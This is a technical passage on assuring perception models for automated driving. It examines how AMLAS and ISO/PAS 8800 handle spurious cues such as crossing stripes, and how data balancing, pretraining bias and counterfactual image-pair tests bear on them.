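The word "inappropriate" is ambiguous. It could mean that the correlation is stronger in the data than in the operating domain, or that the correlation has nothing to do with what makes the label true. Ashmore and colleagues seem to lean toward the first reading, since they distinguish balance, which concerns only the dataset, from completeness, which concerns how the dataset compares with the domain. If 80% of the pedestrians in the ODD cross on stripes, and 10% of the other patches there contain stripes, the dataset matches the ODD, so it passes under the first reading but fails under the second. The second reading is the useful one for spurious cues, because the ODD includes pedestrians on bare asphalt whether or not the dataset matches it.

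Checking for correlations also takes much less work than filling every combination, because each listed cue needs only one small table like the one above. Ten cues need 40 cells instead of 17 million combinations. The check would find the ordinary case, a cue that predicts the label on its own, provided that the team has labels for that cue. It would miss a cue that predicts the label only together with another, such as stripes that matter only at night.

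The 2021 AMLAS guidance retains some of this idea in its treatment of balance. Hawkins and colleagues note that a dataset with equal classes can still be biased in critical features, and mention a model for acute kidney injury whose training data was 93.6% male. Another of their notes says that validation should include statements on feature balance as well as class balance. However, notes and examples in AMLAS only clarify the main text, which contains the obligations. The main text asks for a specified distribution of samples but lets the team decide which variables that distribution covers.

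### German stop signs for British roads

Paterson and colleagues demonstrate the method on a camera system that detects stop signs for a car in the UK. One of the AMLAS authors reuses the example to demonstrate ISO/PAS 8800: Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, wrote it for BSI. The component must detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. For the model, this and two further requirements, on false detections and on position, become a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must hold under all listed conditions. Five data requirements follow:

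| Data requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|
| DR1 (relevance): Images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | A different camera took them, but its performance is comparable and the resolution is identical |
| DR2 (relevance): All road signs in the images occur on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the team removes those with irrelevant signs |
| DR3 (accuracy): Each bounding box contains the entire sign, even if something obscures it | Staff receive training, and the team checks a random sample of boxes |
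| DR4 (balance): There are equally many samples of each UK road sign | The team merges the rare wildlife warnings into one class and drops surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5 (completeness): Samples represent each viable combination of the listed features | The team maps the images to the features and adds synthetic images with heavy rain |

The list behind DR5 has six features. Rain, fog and glare angle have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The features describe the weather, the light and the state of the sign, but not its surroundings, such as trees, buildings or the layout of the road.

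Germans drive on the right and put most of their signs on that side of the road, while the British do the opposite. Removing the German images with irrelevant signs doesn't change where stop signs appear in the remaining images. If the model learned to expect signs on the right of the picture, much as the network of Geirhos and colleagues learned the positions of stars and moons, it could meet its target on German test images but miss more signs in Britain. The data would still satisfy DR1 to DR5 as the example interprets them. Nobody has shown that a model trained this way would make this mistake, but none of the five requirements would lead the team to check for it.

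A stricter reading of DR1 might catch the problem, since images from a car in Britain would show British streets. But the example supports DR1 only with facts about the camera, and Hawkins explains the requirement in terms of the camera's type and mounting position. The notes in the 2021 guidance are more demanding. They recommend that images for a pedestrian detector include the road furniture of the countries where it will operate. They also recommend that a team using American hospital data for a British system state how demographics, policies and equipment differ, and how this affects the validity of the data. A team that followed this advice for the stop signs would have listed the side of the road as a difference.

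Even the listed features are hard to cover. The 2025 definition of completeness requires the features to be present for all classes. Hawkins's data has 43 classes, so the 1,728 combinations become 74,304. The dataset has only about 52,000 images, and the team sets aside a fifth of them for internal testing. The comparison is rough, because not every combination is viable, merging classes lowers the total, and an image may show several signs. Still, the dataset can hardly meet DR5 for every class without many synthetic images.

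Synthetic images can introduce spurious cues. Hawkins adds fog with simple mathematical models, and glare and rain with generative AI, then checks a random sample for relevance and accuracy. A person checking the sample may miss faint traces left by the generator. If the team adds synthetic rain mostly to pictures with stop signs, those traces predict the sign.

The 2021 AMLAS guidance describes a similar case but treats it as a different problem, overfitting. In its example, a team trains a model to tell safe from hazardous situations and adds simulated images, which show hazards more often than the real ones do. Hawkins and colleagues warn that the model may fit the noise in the two sources, including simulator artefacts. The methods they list against overfitting include cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on another. If every part has the same mix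 of real and simulated images, the artefacts predict the hazard in all of them, and a model that uses them scores better in cross-validation.

The model's training starts from the weights of an autonomous truck's network, on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar. The example does not check the truck network's training data against DR1 to DR5, and any spurious cue the network learned from that data could persist in the new model.

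The verification data might compensate for some of this. According to Paterson and colleagues, these data must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete, because they should over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause problems. In the example, the team adds images at the extremes of the listed ranges and images with difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. Hawkins reports that the selected model keeps its required precision of 0.9 until haze reaches a strength of 0.5. These tests are harder than ordinary ones, but they follow the same list of features. The measure is also weak for this purpose, since Zlotnikov and colleagues found that average precision barely reflects the additional misses when the background changes.

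The example only illustrates a method, so a real project to certify a car could be far more thorough. Paterson and colleagues say it is an open question how to justify the four data criteria from a safety perspective.

### Cause and effect in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO publishes only the contents list and introduction of ISO/PAS 8800 for free. For its requirements, this section therefore relies on Hawkins's summary, and for its dataset properties, on *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip maker Qualcomm.

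According to ISO's introduction, the standard contains a causal model of where functional insufficiencies come from, which serves to derive safety requirements and measures against risk. The contents list names a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. The published chain may differ in detail from the one in Burton's 2022 paper, which called on the standard's drafters to refer to such a model. Burton's chain, applied to the pedestrian detector, has five links:

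1. Cause: the team gathered most of its pedestrian images at crossings.
2. Insufficiency: the model relies on stripes.
3. Triggering condition: someone steps onto bare asphalt.
4. Erroneous output: the model reports nobody.
5. Failure: no later processing step corrects the error, and the vehicle does not brake.

A team can break the chain by removing the cause, such as with better data, or by keeping the error from reaching the brakes, such as with a radar. Burton also describes how an engineer can start from a suspected type of insufficiency and work out its causes and effects, or start from a failure during validation and trace it back. The second approach is more useful for defeater D1 because it doesn't require a prior suspicion, so tracing back from a missed pedestrian can reveal a cue that nobody had listed.

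Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector lists spurious correlations as a cause of false positives. To address them during design, Burton proposes a measure applied to the training set, with "conceptual disentanglement" as the metric. This term usually refers to how separately a model represents different concepts, such as stripes and people. Burton also proposes checks during operation, with diagnostic coverage, the proportion of errors detected, as the metric.

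Missed pedestrians appear in a different row of the table, under a lack of generalisation. The measures listed there are a balanced training set and a comparison with sensor data. The table is only an excerpt, and one model can make the errors in both rows for the same reason.

### Dataset safety analysis

The data clause of ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins summarises it, applies the same causal thinking to datasets. The team must define a dataset lifecycle, from gathering to maintenance, that allows for revisions when the safety requirements change or when insufficiencies appear after deployment. It must identify the safety properties that its data should have, and analyse the data for potential insufficiencies, their root causes, and their potential to violate a safety requirement on the AI system. The dataset requirements must then address those insufficiencies, specify countermeasures, and be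 traceable to the safety requirements.

An entry for the pedestrian detector might read as follows:

- Potential insufficiency: 80% of the pedestrian patches contain stripes, but only 10% of the other patches do.
- Root cause: The camera crews filmed at crossings because they found pedestrians there quickly.
- Potential violation: The miss rate away from crossings exceeds the 3% in G3.1.
- Countermeasure: Film pedestrians on streets without crossings, and film empty crossings.

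Dataset safety analysis is better suited to finding a spurious cue than a completeness check is, because it covers how the data came about. People who know where the crews parked may identify the stripes as a possible cue before anyone has trained a model. In the published edition, this analysis takes up about six of the data clause's roughly 15 pages, more than any other part.

Even so, the requirement does not name correlations as a kind of insufficiency, so a team could list only problems such as missing night scenes and wrong labels in its analysis. The BSI example does not help with this, because it goes directly from the four AMLAS criteria to DR1 to DR5 without such an analysis. Hawkins states that the example omits some of the standard's requirements.

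Abbaspour and colleagues describe the lifecycle as a V, with requirements, design and implementation down one side and verification and validation up the other. Maintenance continues during operation. Verification checks the dataset against its specification, while validation checks whether it serves its purpose in realistic scenarios. A dataset full of crossings can pass verification if the specification does not mention stripes. Validation might expose the problem, but only if its scenarios include people who cross elsewhere.

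### Nine dataset properties

Abbaspour and colleagues list nine safety properties from the standard: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. They explain completeness and independence with examples and refer readers to the standard for detailed explanations.

In ISO/PAS 8800, completeness means that all required data elements, including metadata, are filled in, and that the data cover the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible perturbations. A dataset without night scenes is incomplete if the vehicle will drive at night. This definition is broader than the one in AMLAS. Including metadata helps with spurious cues, because a team that records whether each image contains a crossing can immediately compute how crossings correlate with the label. Safety-critical scenarios could include a person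 who steps out far from any crossing. But like the AMLAS definitions, this one concerns coverage and not correlation.

Representativeness is the closest counterpart to relevance in AMLAS. In ordinary statistical usage, a dataset is representative if its proportions match those of the population, here everything the vehicle encounters in its ODD. Burton likewise recommends that test inputs reflect the expected distribution in the ODD. Representativeness helps if crossings are more common in the data than on the road, but not if they are equally common in both, because a representative dataset then reproduces the link between pedestrians and stripes.

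Representativeness can conflict with the countermeasure in the safety analysis. A team that films extra pedestrians on bare asphalt until stripes no longer predict the label makes its training data less like the ODD. Paterson and colleagues resolve a similar conflict by allowing verification data to over-represent difficult cases. The same solution works here if the team justifies using one distribution without the correlation for training and another that matches the ODD for estimating the overall miss rate in G2.

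Independence means no information leaks between datasets through their sources or how the team collected them. Putting successive frames of one video into both the training and the test set violates independence, as does taking all the data from the same streets in the same weather and traffic. Abbaspour and colleagues describe leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target variable that inflates performance estimates. They cite a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets whose training and test parts often show the same places. Models that predict road maps did significantly worse once the researchers separated the parts by location.

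Of the nine properties, independence is therefore the most likely to expose a spurious cue, including an unlisted one. Suppose the detector has learned to expect people beside a particular row of shops. Its performance would drop on a test set from another district, even if nobody had thought of the shops. The same test would not reveal reliance on crossing stripes if crossings were as common in that district, because the detector could still use the cue. AMLAS partly achieves the same effect by keeping the verification data away from the developers. Hawkins and colleagues mention greater independence between datasets, for example by using data from different hospitals, only in a note.

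Abbaspour and colleagues write that teams usually split their data so that labels and attributes have the same proportions in the training and test sets. This makes the comparison between the two sets fair, but if stripes are one of the attributes, it also ensures that using them as a shortcut improves the model's test score.

### Feature checks in the annex

Some of the advice in ISO/PAS 8800 concerns the model instead of the data. In the August 2024 draft, Annex G on architectural and development measures has a group of headings on safety measures for training. One heading, "Verifying feature selection", suggests a check of the input features that a model uses. Another is "Attention or saliency maps". A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influence the output, so it might highlight the stripes under a pedestrian. A third is "Interpretable latent features", which are quantities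 inside the model that a person can understand, such as one that rises whenever stripes are in view.

All three could help a team look for spurious cues, but the annex is informative, so conformity with the standard does not depend on them. In the draft's contents list, saliency maps, interpretable features and the next topic all start on the same page, so the first two together take up less than a page. An engineer would need other sources to decide how strong the evidence from a saliency map is.

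### Where a search for spurious cues could fit

No obligation in the AMLAS stages from scoping to verification tells a team to look for spurious cues, and none of the ISO/PAS 8800 requirements in Hawkins's summary mentions them by name. Both do contain obligations general enough to include such a search:

| Place | Status | What the detector's team could do there |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS: robustness requirements on the model | Required, with content up to the team | Adopt G3.2, the limit on the effect of removing stripes |
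| AMLAS: emergent behaviour | Required once a team identifies behaviour that may contribute to a hazard | Treat reliance on stripes as such behaviour |
| AMLAS: types of data requirement | Four types required, others possible | Add a limit on the correlation between a listed cue and the label |
| ISO/PAS 8800: dataset safety analysis | Required | Record the correlation, its root cause and a countermeasure |
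| ISO/PAS 8800: verification | Required | Test for reliance as an unintended property |
| ISO/PAS 8800: Annex G | Informative | Check which features the model uses |

In AMLAS, the robustness requirements are the most effective place to address spurious cues, because the later stages depend on them. The team must derive data requirements from them and carry out at least one verification activity for each robustness requirement. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues give the example that the component "shall identify a person irrespective of their pose". Replacing pose with road markings would require the component to identify a person whether or not there are stripes on the road. They also recommend that teams consider the known failure modes of their technology when listing dimensions of variation, which for neural networks include shortcut learning.

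The clause on emergent behaviour is stronger in one respect, because the team must derive requirements that prevent the behaviour. However, it applies only after someone has noticed the behaviour, so a team that has never compared pedestrians on and off crossings has nothing to report.

In ISO/PAS 8800, the dataset safety analysis deals with the correlation in the data, while the verification clause deals with what the model does with it. According to Hawkins, verification must provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties", and reliance on stripes is surely an unintended property. One method for deriving test cases is error guessing, in which engineers use their knowledge and experience to predict where a system will fail. An experienced engineer might guess that stripes will cause failures. The BSI example does nothing of this kind for stop signs, so it doesn't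 show how much evidence would be enough.

The standard also requires the team to report known insufficiencies, and the part of the input space they affect, to the people responsible for the whole vehicle. If the detector misses too many pedestrians away from crossings and the team cannot correct this, the designers could make the vehicle rely more on radar there or drive more slowly. The report is useful even when nobody knows whether the stripes or the parked vans cause the misses.

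A data requirement could limit the correlation directly: "The share of patches with stripes shall differ by at most five percentage points between pedestrian patches and others." The dataset with 80% and 10% fails this requirement because its shares differ by 70 points. The five-point limit is invented, and a detector trained on data that meet it may still use the stripes. But a reviewer can check the requirement with a single table, and the team has to name the cue to write it.

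Identifying the cues remains the hard part, and neither method offers a procedure for it. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose one possible approach in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*. They use causal models to derive detailed requirements on models and data from engineers' existing knowledge, and demonstrate this on an industrial fault detection system. They regard the approach as a vision that needs further research.

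For the pedestrian detector, engineers could draw an arrow from each thing in the street to whatever it influences. A crossing influences where people walk and also puts stripes in the picture. The stripes predict people without being part of them, so they belong on the list of possible spurious cues. The same reasoning applies to traffic lights, lowered kerbs and bus stops. Engineers would not find the traces of an image generator this way unless someone also drew how the dataset was made, including the crews, the cameras and the synthetic rain.

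## Can requirements on the data show that a cue was not learned?

An argument from the data is attractive because a safety team can check its data before it has a finished model, and a reviewer can repeat the check later. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019) treat training data as the low-level requirements of a learned component, the detailed instructions that a programmer would otherwise turn into code. They want confidence in nine things, including that the data contain no bias.

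Applied to spurious cues, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The team has listed the cues.
- The training data break the link between each listed cue and the label.
- A model trained on such data has no reason to use the cues.
- So the model does not use them.

Suppose that the pedestrian detector's team has 10,000 images:

| | With a crossing | Without a crossing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
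| Pedestrian | 4,800 | 200 | 5,000 |
| No pedestrian | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

These data would pass simple checks on balance and coverage, as the earlier table of image patches did. Yet a rule that ignores people and reports a pedestrian whenever there is a crossing is right for 4,800 + 4,000 images, or 88%. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) proposes a more formal scheme that could also miss this problem. The team maps each scenario in the ODD to the images that show it, then checks that every scenario has images, that it has enough of them, and that the dataset represents the ODD without bias. These data pass if 200 images are enough and the proportions match the ODD.

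### Searching for cues to list

Crossings are on the list because someone thought of them. A computer can propose further candidates by measuring what else accompanies pedestrians in the data. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, did this for all pairs of the 80 object categories in COCO, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\log\left[\,p(a,b)/\big(p(a)\,p(b)\big)\right]}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

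Here p(a) is the share of images that contain a, and p(a,b) is the share that contain both a and b. The score is 0 if the two occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they only ever occur together, and −1 if they never occur together. Toasters and microwaves score high, while toasters and cars score low. Pedestrians and crossings in the table above score 0.69. A team could rank hundreds of kinds of object by this score and examine the highest.

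The search needs labels for everything it compares. COCO has no category for zebra crossings, so a search of its labels would miss them as a possible cue. Zlotnikov and colleagues avoided hand labelling by running a detector that accepts any object name over a large collection of scene photographs. But Gairola and colleagues found that such detectors also depend on context. If the detector recognises a crossing more readily when people are walking on it, its labels will exaggerate the correlation between crossings and people.

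Some cues are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) studied the traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. It found that, in about 40 million captioned web images with camera data, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. If one crew films busy crossings and another films empty roads with a different camera, the camera predicts the label. Comparing the labels with each field in the image files would reveal this correlation, which people would miss by looking at the images.

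A search can also examine the model's behaviour. *SpurLens* (2025) identifies cues automatically and sorts images by how strongly each cue appears in them. When asked to describe images in detail, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL mentioned an absent object in 8.8% of images with strong cues for that object and in 1.4% of images with weak cues.

These searches add cues to the list but can't show that it is complete, because they miss any cue that has neither a name in the tool's vocabulary nor a field in the image file. The argument from data can therefore cover only listed cues, and defeater D1, the doubt about unlisted cues, remains.

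### Breaking the link

The five-point limit from the earlier example can serve as a requirement on the detector's training data, with a second sentence added:

> The share of images with a crossing shall differ by at most five percentage points between images with and without pedestrians. At least a fifth of the images in each class shall show a crossing, and at least a fifth shall show none.

The 10,000 images fail the requirement because 96% of those with a pedestrian show a crossing, compared with only 20% of those without a pedestrian. The requirement's second sentence is needed because a team could otherwise equalise the shares by deleting every image of a crossing, which would leave the model with no examples from which to learn that crossings don't matter.

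Percentage points suit a cue that is either present or absent. For a cue with many values, such as the camera model, the team can calculate mutual information, which measures how many bits of information the cue C provides about the label Y:

$$I(Y;C)=\sum_{y,c} p(y,c)\,\log_2\frac{p(y,c)}{p(y)\,p(c)}$$

In the example, the label contains one bit and the crossing provides 0.50 of it. With shares of 52.5% and 47.5%, which barely meet the requirement, the crossing would provide about 0.002 bits. A team that labels crossings in only a sample of its images has to allow for chance. In a sample of 400 images, two unrelated features show about 0.002 bits on average, so 400 images are too few to confirm that the data meet the limit.

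A detector classifies regions of an image, so the team should compare the regions around people with those around similar objects, such as posts. The team should also repeat the calculation separately for day and night, because opposite correlations could cancel out in the combined data.

It is hard to say which tolerance is strict enough. Stojnić and colleagues used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. In ImageNet-1k, a standard training dataset, they measured a V of only 0.047 between an image's compression settings and its subject. Yet when they removed this association, the trained network retained less information about the compression. Shares of 52.5% and 47.5% correspond to a similar V of 0.05. The comparison is rough, because compression settings have many values and information inside a network need not affect its output, but it is a reason not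 to assume that a five-point difference is harmless.

The team could meet the requirement by filming 4,600 more pedestrians away from crossings and 3,000 more empty crossings, which would bring both shares to 50%. It could instead discard images until every cell holds 200, but this would leave only 800 of the 10,000. A third option is to keep all the images and weight them. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define a jointly balanced dataset as one in which each image has the weight

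$$w(y,c)=\frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)}$$

Each pedestrian without a crossing then counts 10.5 times, and each pedestrian with one counts 0.6 times. The weighted data have no correlation, but they still contain only 200 images of people away from crossings.

### The conflict with representative data

Data that meet the new requirement do not represent an ODD in which 96% of pedestrians are at crossings. The earlier detector that misses 1% of people at crossings and 6% elsewhere has a miss rate of 1.2% in this ODD, but 3.5% in a set where half of the pedestrians are away from crossings. Only the 1.2% figure estimates the miss rate in operation. The team can calculate it from the decorrelated set by measuring the miss rate for each group and weighting it by that group's share of pedestrians in the ODD, provided that it knows those shares.

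Decorrelated training data also distort the detector's scores. The model that best fits decorrelated data would give the dim figure at dusk a score of 50% both on a crossing and on bare asphalt, instead of the earlier 89% and 18%. If the earlier shares also hold on the road, both 50% scores are wrong as probabilities, so the team should choose the detection threshold using representative data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, in which using a spurious cue can improve performance on data that resemble the training data.

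Separate distributions for training and verification remove most of the conflict, as the discussion of representativeness noted. The requirements could be as follows:

| Dataset | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nearly equal shares of crossings in both classes | Remove the incentive to use crossings |
| Internal test data | A crossing label on every image, and enough images in all four cells | Choose the model that does best in its worst cell |
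| Verification data, representative part | Same proportions as the ODD | Estimate the overall miss rate for G2 |
| Verification data, targeted part | 2,500 pedestrians away from crossings | Test G3.1, the 3% limit for these people |

The targeted part is necessary because 5,000 representative pedestrians include only 200 away from crossings. The team can have 95% confidence that the true miss rate for pedestrians away from crossings is below 3% only if the detector misses at most one of 200, or at most about 60 of 2,500.

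Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) report in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that labels matter most in the internal test data. They compared seven training methods on four benchmarks. Accuracy in the worst cell fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method, when they chose models by average accuracy instead of worst-cell accuracy. A team could therefore balance its training data carefully and still lose much of the benefit by choosing a model by its average accuracy.

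### Why new images are not enough

A verification set that shares the correlation cannot show whether the model relies on crossings, even if all the images are new. When crossings appear in 96% of the set's pedestrian images and 20% of its other images, the rule that uses only crossings again scores 88%.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, measured how misleading such a test can be. They overlaid handwritten digits with textures and varied how often the texture matched the digit during training. They then tested the classifiers on new digits, either with the same rate of matches or with the texture of a different digit:

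| Texture matches digit in training | Accuracy with the same rate of matches | Accuracy with a conflicting texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 50.5% |
| 75% | 91.2% | 38.3% |
| 100% | 98.7% | 0.5% |

The more the classifiers relied on texture, the higher they scored on the ordinary test, so a reviewer who saw only that score (the middle column) would choose the classifier that relied on texture most.

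### Does balancing remove reliance?

The chance-level condition in this experiment supports the premise that a model will ignore a cue if using it does not improve its predictions in training. A conflicting texture barely changed accuracy, and the classifiers chose the texture's digit in 5.1% of cases, compared with the 4.6% expected if their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. However, the textures were artificial, and the researchers controlled exactly how the textures related to the digits.

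Results on photographs are less clear-cut and depend on how the data are balanced. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used two datasets that later became standard. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. Waterbirds consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and most of the backgrounds match the bird. The researchers measured worst-group error, which is the highest error in any cell of a table like the one for crossings.

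On CelebA, ordinary training gave an average error of 4.6% but a worst-group error above 50%. Giving the rare images more weight reduced worst-group error to 25.6% in a very small network, but in large networks worst-group error exceeded 60%. The large networks fitted every training image, apparently by memorising the rare ones and using the cue for the others. Discarding images until the cells were equal in size reduced worst-group error to 15.1% with only 3.4% of the data, although average error rose to 11.1%. For the pedestrian detector, this is a reason to film more people away from crossings instead of giving the same 200 images a weight of 10.5.

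Youbi Idrissi and colleagues obtained better results with pretrained networks and careful tuning. Ordinary training already reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA and 85.5% on Waterbirds. Making the cells equal in size raised these figures to 85.6% and 89.1%. Weighting did almost as well, but it is sensitive to when training stops. Even after balancing, the networks still misclassified 11 to 14% of the worst group. Some of those images may be harder to classify, so the remaining error may not all be due to reliance on the cue.

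*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a larger gain on Waterbirds, from 57.3% to 80.8%, without using background labels during retraining. The method flags images that probably contradict the cue and gives them more weight, although it flags about twice as many as it should. The result comes from a single run on one dataset and is below what Youbi Idrissi and colleagues achieved with ordinary training, so better tuning might account for much of the gain.

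Schrouff and colleagues showed that balancing can fail even when the count is exactly right. They trained networks to tell small digits from large ones, with coloured noise at the top of each image as the cue. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%, and the researchers could no longer read the cue from the network's internal representation. When they added a green cross whose position also correlated with the label, but balanced only the original cue, worst-group accuracy was 55.5%. A team that balances crossings but overlooks traffic lights could have the same problem.

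In another version, the colour of the noise depended on both the label and the balanced factor. The colour still predicted the label after balancing, and the network misclassified every image in one group. Street scenes have similar features. The contrast between dark trousers and white paint, for example, depends on both the person and the crossing. A table of pedestrians and crossings cannot show whether such a feature still predicts the label.

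A detector can still need the crossing even when every person is clearly visible. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. One feature in their data determined the label perfectly, as a clearly visible person would, while a numerically larger one agreed with it 90% of the time. A linear model fitted all 1,000 training examples, but its accuracy was below 40% on data where the larger feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model had used the larger feature for most examples and random noise to fit the exceptions, because this required smaller weights. The result does not show that balancing fails, because the theorem behind it applies only when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data.

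Training against the correlation still only partly helps recent detectors. Gairola and colleagues found that models recognised objects in COCO photographs less well when the objects appeared with unusual companions. The gap ranged from 5.4 percentage points for a specialised detector to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions. It was smaller for larger models but did not disappear. The researchers then pasted objects that rarely occur together into the training images. This narrowed the gap by up to 23.0 points on their computer-generated test scenes, but by at most 1.6 points on photographs. A team that verified such a measure only on synthetic images would therefore greatly overestimate its benefit. Zlotnikov and colleagues also recovered only part of the lost performance when they trained detectors on images with altered contexts.

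The benefit of balancing may also be hard to see when the correlation is moderate. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested several countermeasures, alone and with rebalancing, on data in which the correlation was reversed. On artificial digit images, none helped substantially until more than 85% of the training images with the cue had the corresponding label. At 95%, most improved the AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, by about 5 to 10%. The results on chest X-rays varied more. In the pedestrian example, 83% of the images with crossings contain a pedestrian. The detector may rely less on this correlation than on a stronger one, but then comparing the detector before and after balancing may provide little evidence that balancing worked.

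### Correlations from pretraining and retraining

Teams usually build a detector on a backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features. Someone else has already trained this backbone on a large collection of images, and correlations in that collection can influence the detector even if the team's own data are perfectly balanced.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and captions, most often labelled images with railway tracks in the background as locomotive, bullet train or freight car. This is probably because tracks and trains often appear together in its training data. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) measured how much ten backbones depend on context by using them to find matching objects. When everything around the object was filled in with grey, the share of correct top matches fell from 88.2% to 59.3% for DINOv2-G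 and from 76.7% to 37.0% for EVA-02-CLIP. The grey fill is unusual, so it may account for part of the loss.

Further training may remove such dependence, depending on how the team does it. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in a pretraining set, then adapted the pretrained network to new tasks. In one experiment, the new data contained the square equally often in every class. The network remained sensitive to the square if the researchers froze the backbone and trained only the last layer, but not if they trained all the layers.

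But training all the layers was not enough when the new data lacked the cue. Networks pretrained on ImageNet associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. They still reacted to such shapes after full training on CIFAR-10, a small collection without tennis balls, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. Salman and colleagues explain this with a linear model in which each training step changes the weights only in directions that occur in the new data, so dependence on an absent feature does not change. The requirement for the detector therefore has to include a minimum share of crossings.

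Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They trained all the layers and found that a backbone's gender bias affected only 4 of 11 tasks on CelebA. The effect disappeared with enough new images, about 500 for recognising earrings and about 4,000 for bags under the eyes. In one case, changing a proportion in the new data from 20% to 30% nearly halved the bias without reducing performance. They recommend choosing new data that counteract the backbone's bias, even if the data then no longer resemble the test set. A team can do this deliberately only if it knows the bias, and the backbone's developer may not publish the training data.

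Some measures also reduce reliance on cues that nobody has listed. Stojnić and colleagues found that blurring images, varying their colours and converting some to greyscale during training made networks much less sensitive to traces of cameras and image processing. Countermeasures against compression traces also reduced sensitivity to other traces. These measures help against differences between camera crews, but they do not remove a cue such as stripes, which stay visible after all of these changes.

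The link between cue and label can also return after the team has broken it. Park and colleagues trained networks on photographs with textures that matched the object only by chance, then continued training on data where the texture predicted the object. Accuracy on images with conflicting textures fell from 30.5% to 4.7% after one pass through the new data, and to zero after 48 passes. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the usual practice in driving, where developers repeatedly collect a model's errors on the road, correct the labels and retrain. If the new images reflect ordinary traffic, most of the pedestrians in them may again be at crossings. The team therefore has to apply its requirement to the data for every retraining.

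## What do tests that change only the cue establish?

Balanced training data may remove the benefit of using crossings, but a team has to examine a particular detector to find out whether it uses them. The most direct way is a counterfactual test, in which the team checks whether the output changes between two inputs that differ only in the cue.

Software engineers call the general idea metamorphic testing. The tester checks a relation between two outputs instead of comparing each output with a known correct answer. *AutoMT* (2025) automates this for driving systems, for example by adding objects to real road images or turning a dry scene into a rainy one.

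### How to build a pair

Goal G3.2 limits the effect of removing stripes to half a percentage point. A test of it could go as follows:

1. Choose the cue and its levels. The team decides to compare clearly painted stripes with bare asphalt.
2. Sample the scenes. It draws images from the ODD that show a pedestrian on a crossing within braking distance.
3. Protect the pedestrian. It marks the person's outline and shadow as an area that must not change.
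4. Change the cue. It replaces the stripes with asphalt and leaves the traffic lights, the kerb and everyone else in place.
5. Inspect the pair. It does this before anyone has seen the detector's output, so that the results can't influence which pairs it keeps.
6. Run the same version of the detector on both images, with the same threshold.
7. Compare the detections. If a detection counts only when the box contains the whole person, each pair has one of four outcomes: found in both images, missed in both, lost without the stripes, or gained without them.

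Running both the original and edited images is harder if the model takes more than one image at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes replacing a driving model's front camera image with an edited one, keeping all other inputs fixed, and rerunning the planner. This isolates the effect of that one image. But if a detector also uses earlier frames or a second camera, those images still show the stripes, and the test will underestimate how much the detector relies on the stripes. The team then has to edit every view consistently. To keep frames consistent, *AutoMT* generates a video from the edited image instead of editing frame by frame.

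The team can also run the test in the other direction, by painting stripes under people on bare asphalt. This tests the model on the pedestrians in G3.1, who may be half hidden behind a van. A removal test leaves them out because it covers only people on crossings. In the earlier example, adding stripes under 400 such people reduced the misses from 24 to 10.

A detector that never reports anyone passes both tests, so the team also needs pairs in which the correct answer changes. For instance, the team can erase the pedestrian and keep the crossing. If the detector still reports a person there, the stripes may be causing a false alarm.

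### Staged recordings, simulation and image editing

There are three main ways to produce the two images:

| Method | Control | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged recordings | Good for objects, weaker for light and weather | Real camera and real road, but usually a dummy | High for every pair |
| Simulation | Exact | Limited by the rendering | High at the start, then low for every pair |
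| Generative image editing | Uncertain, because the editor may change other things | Real photograph outside the edited area | Low for every pair, plus the cost of checking |

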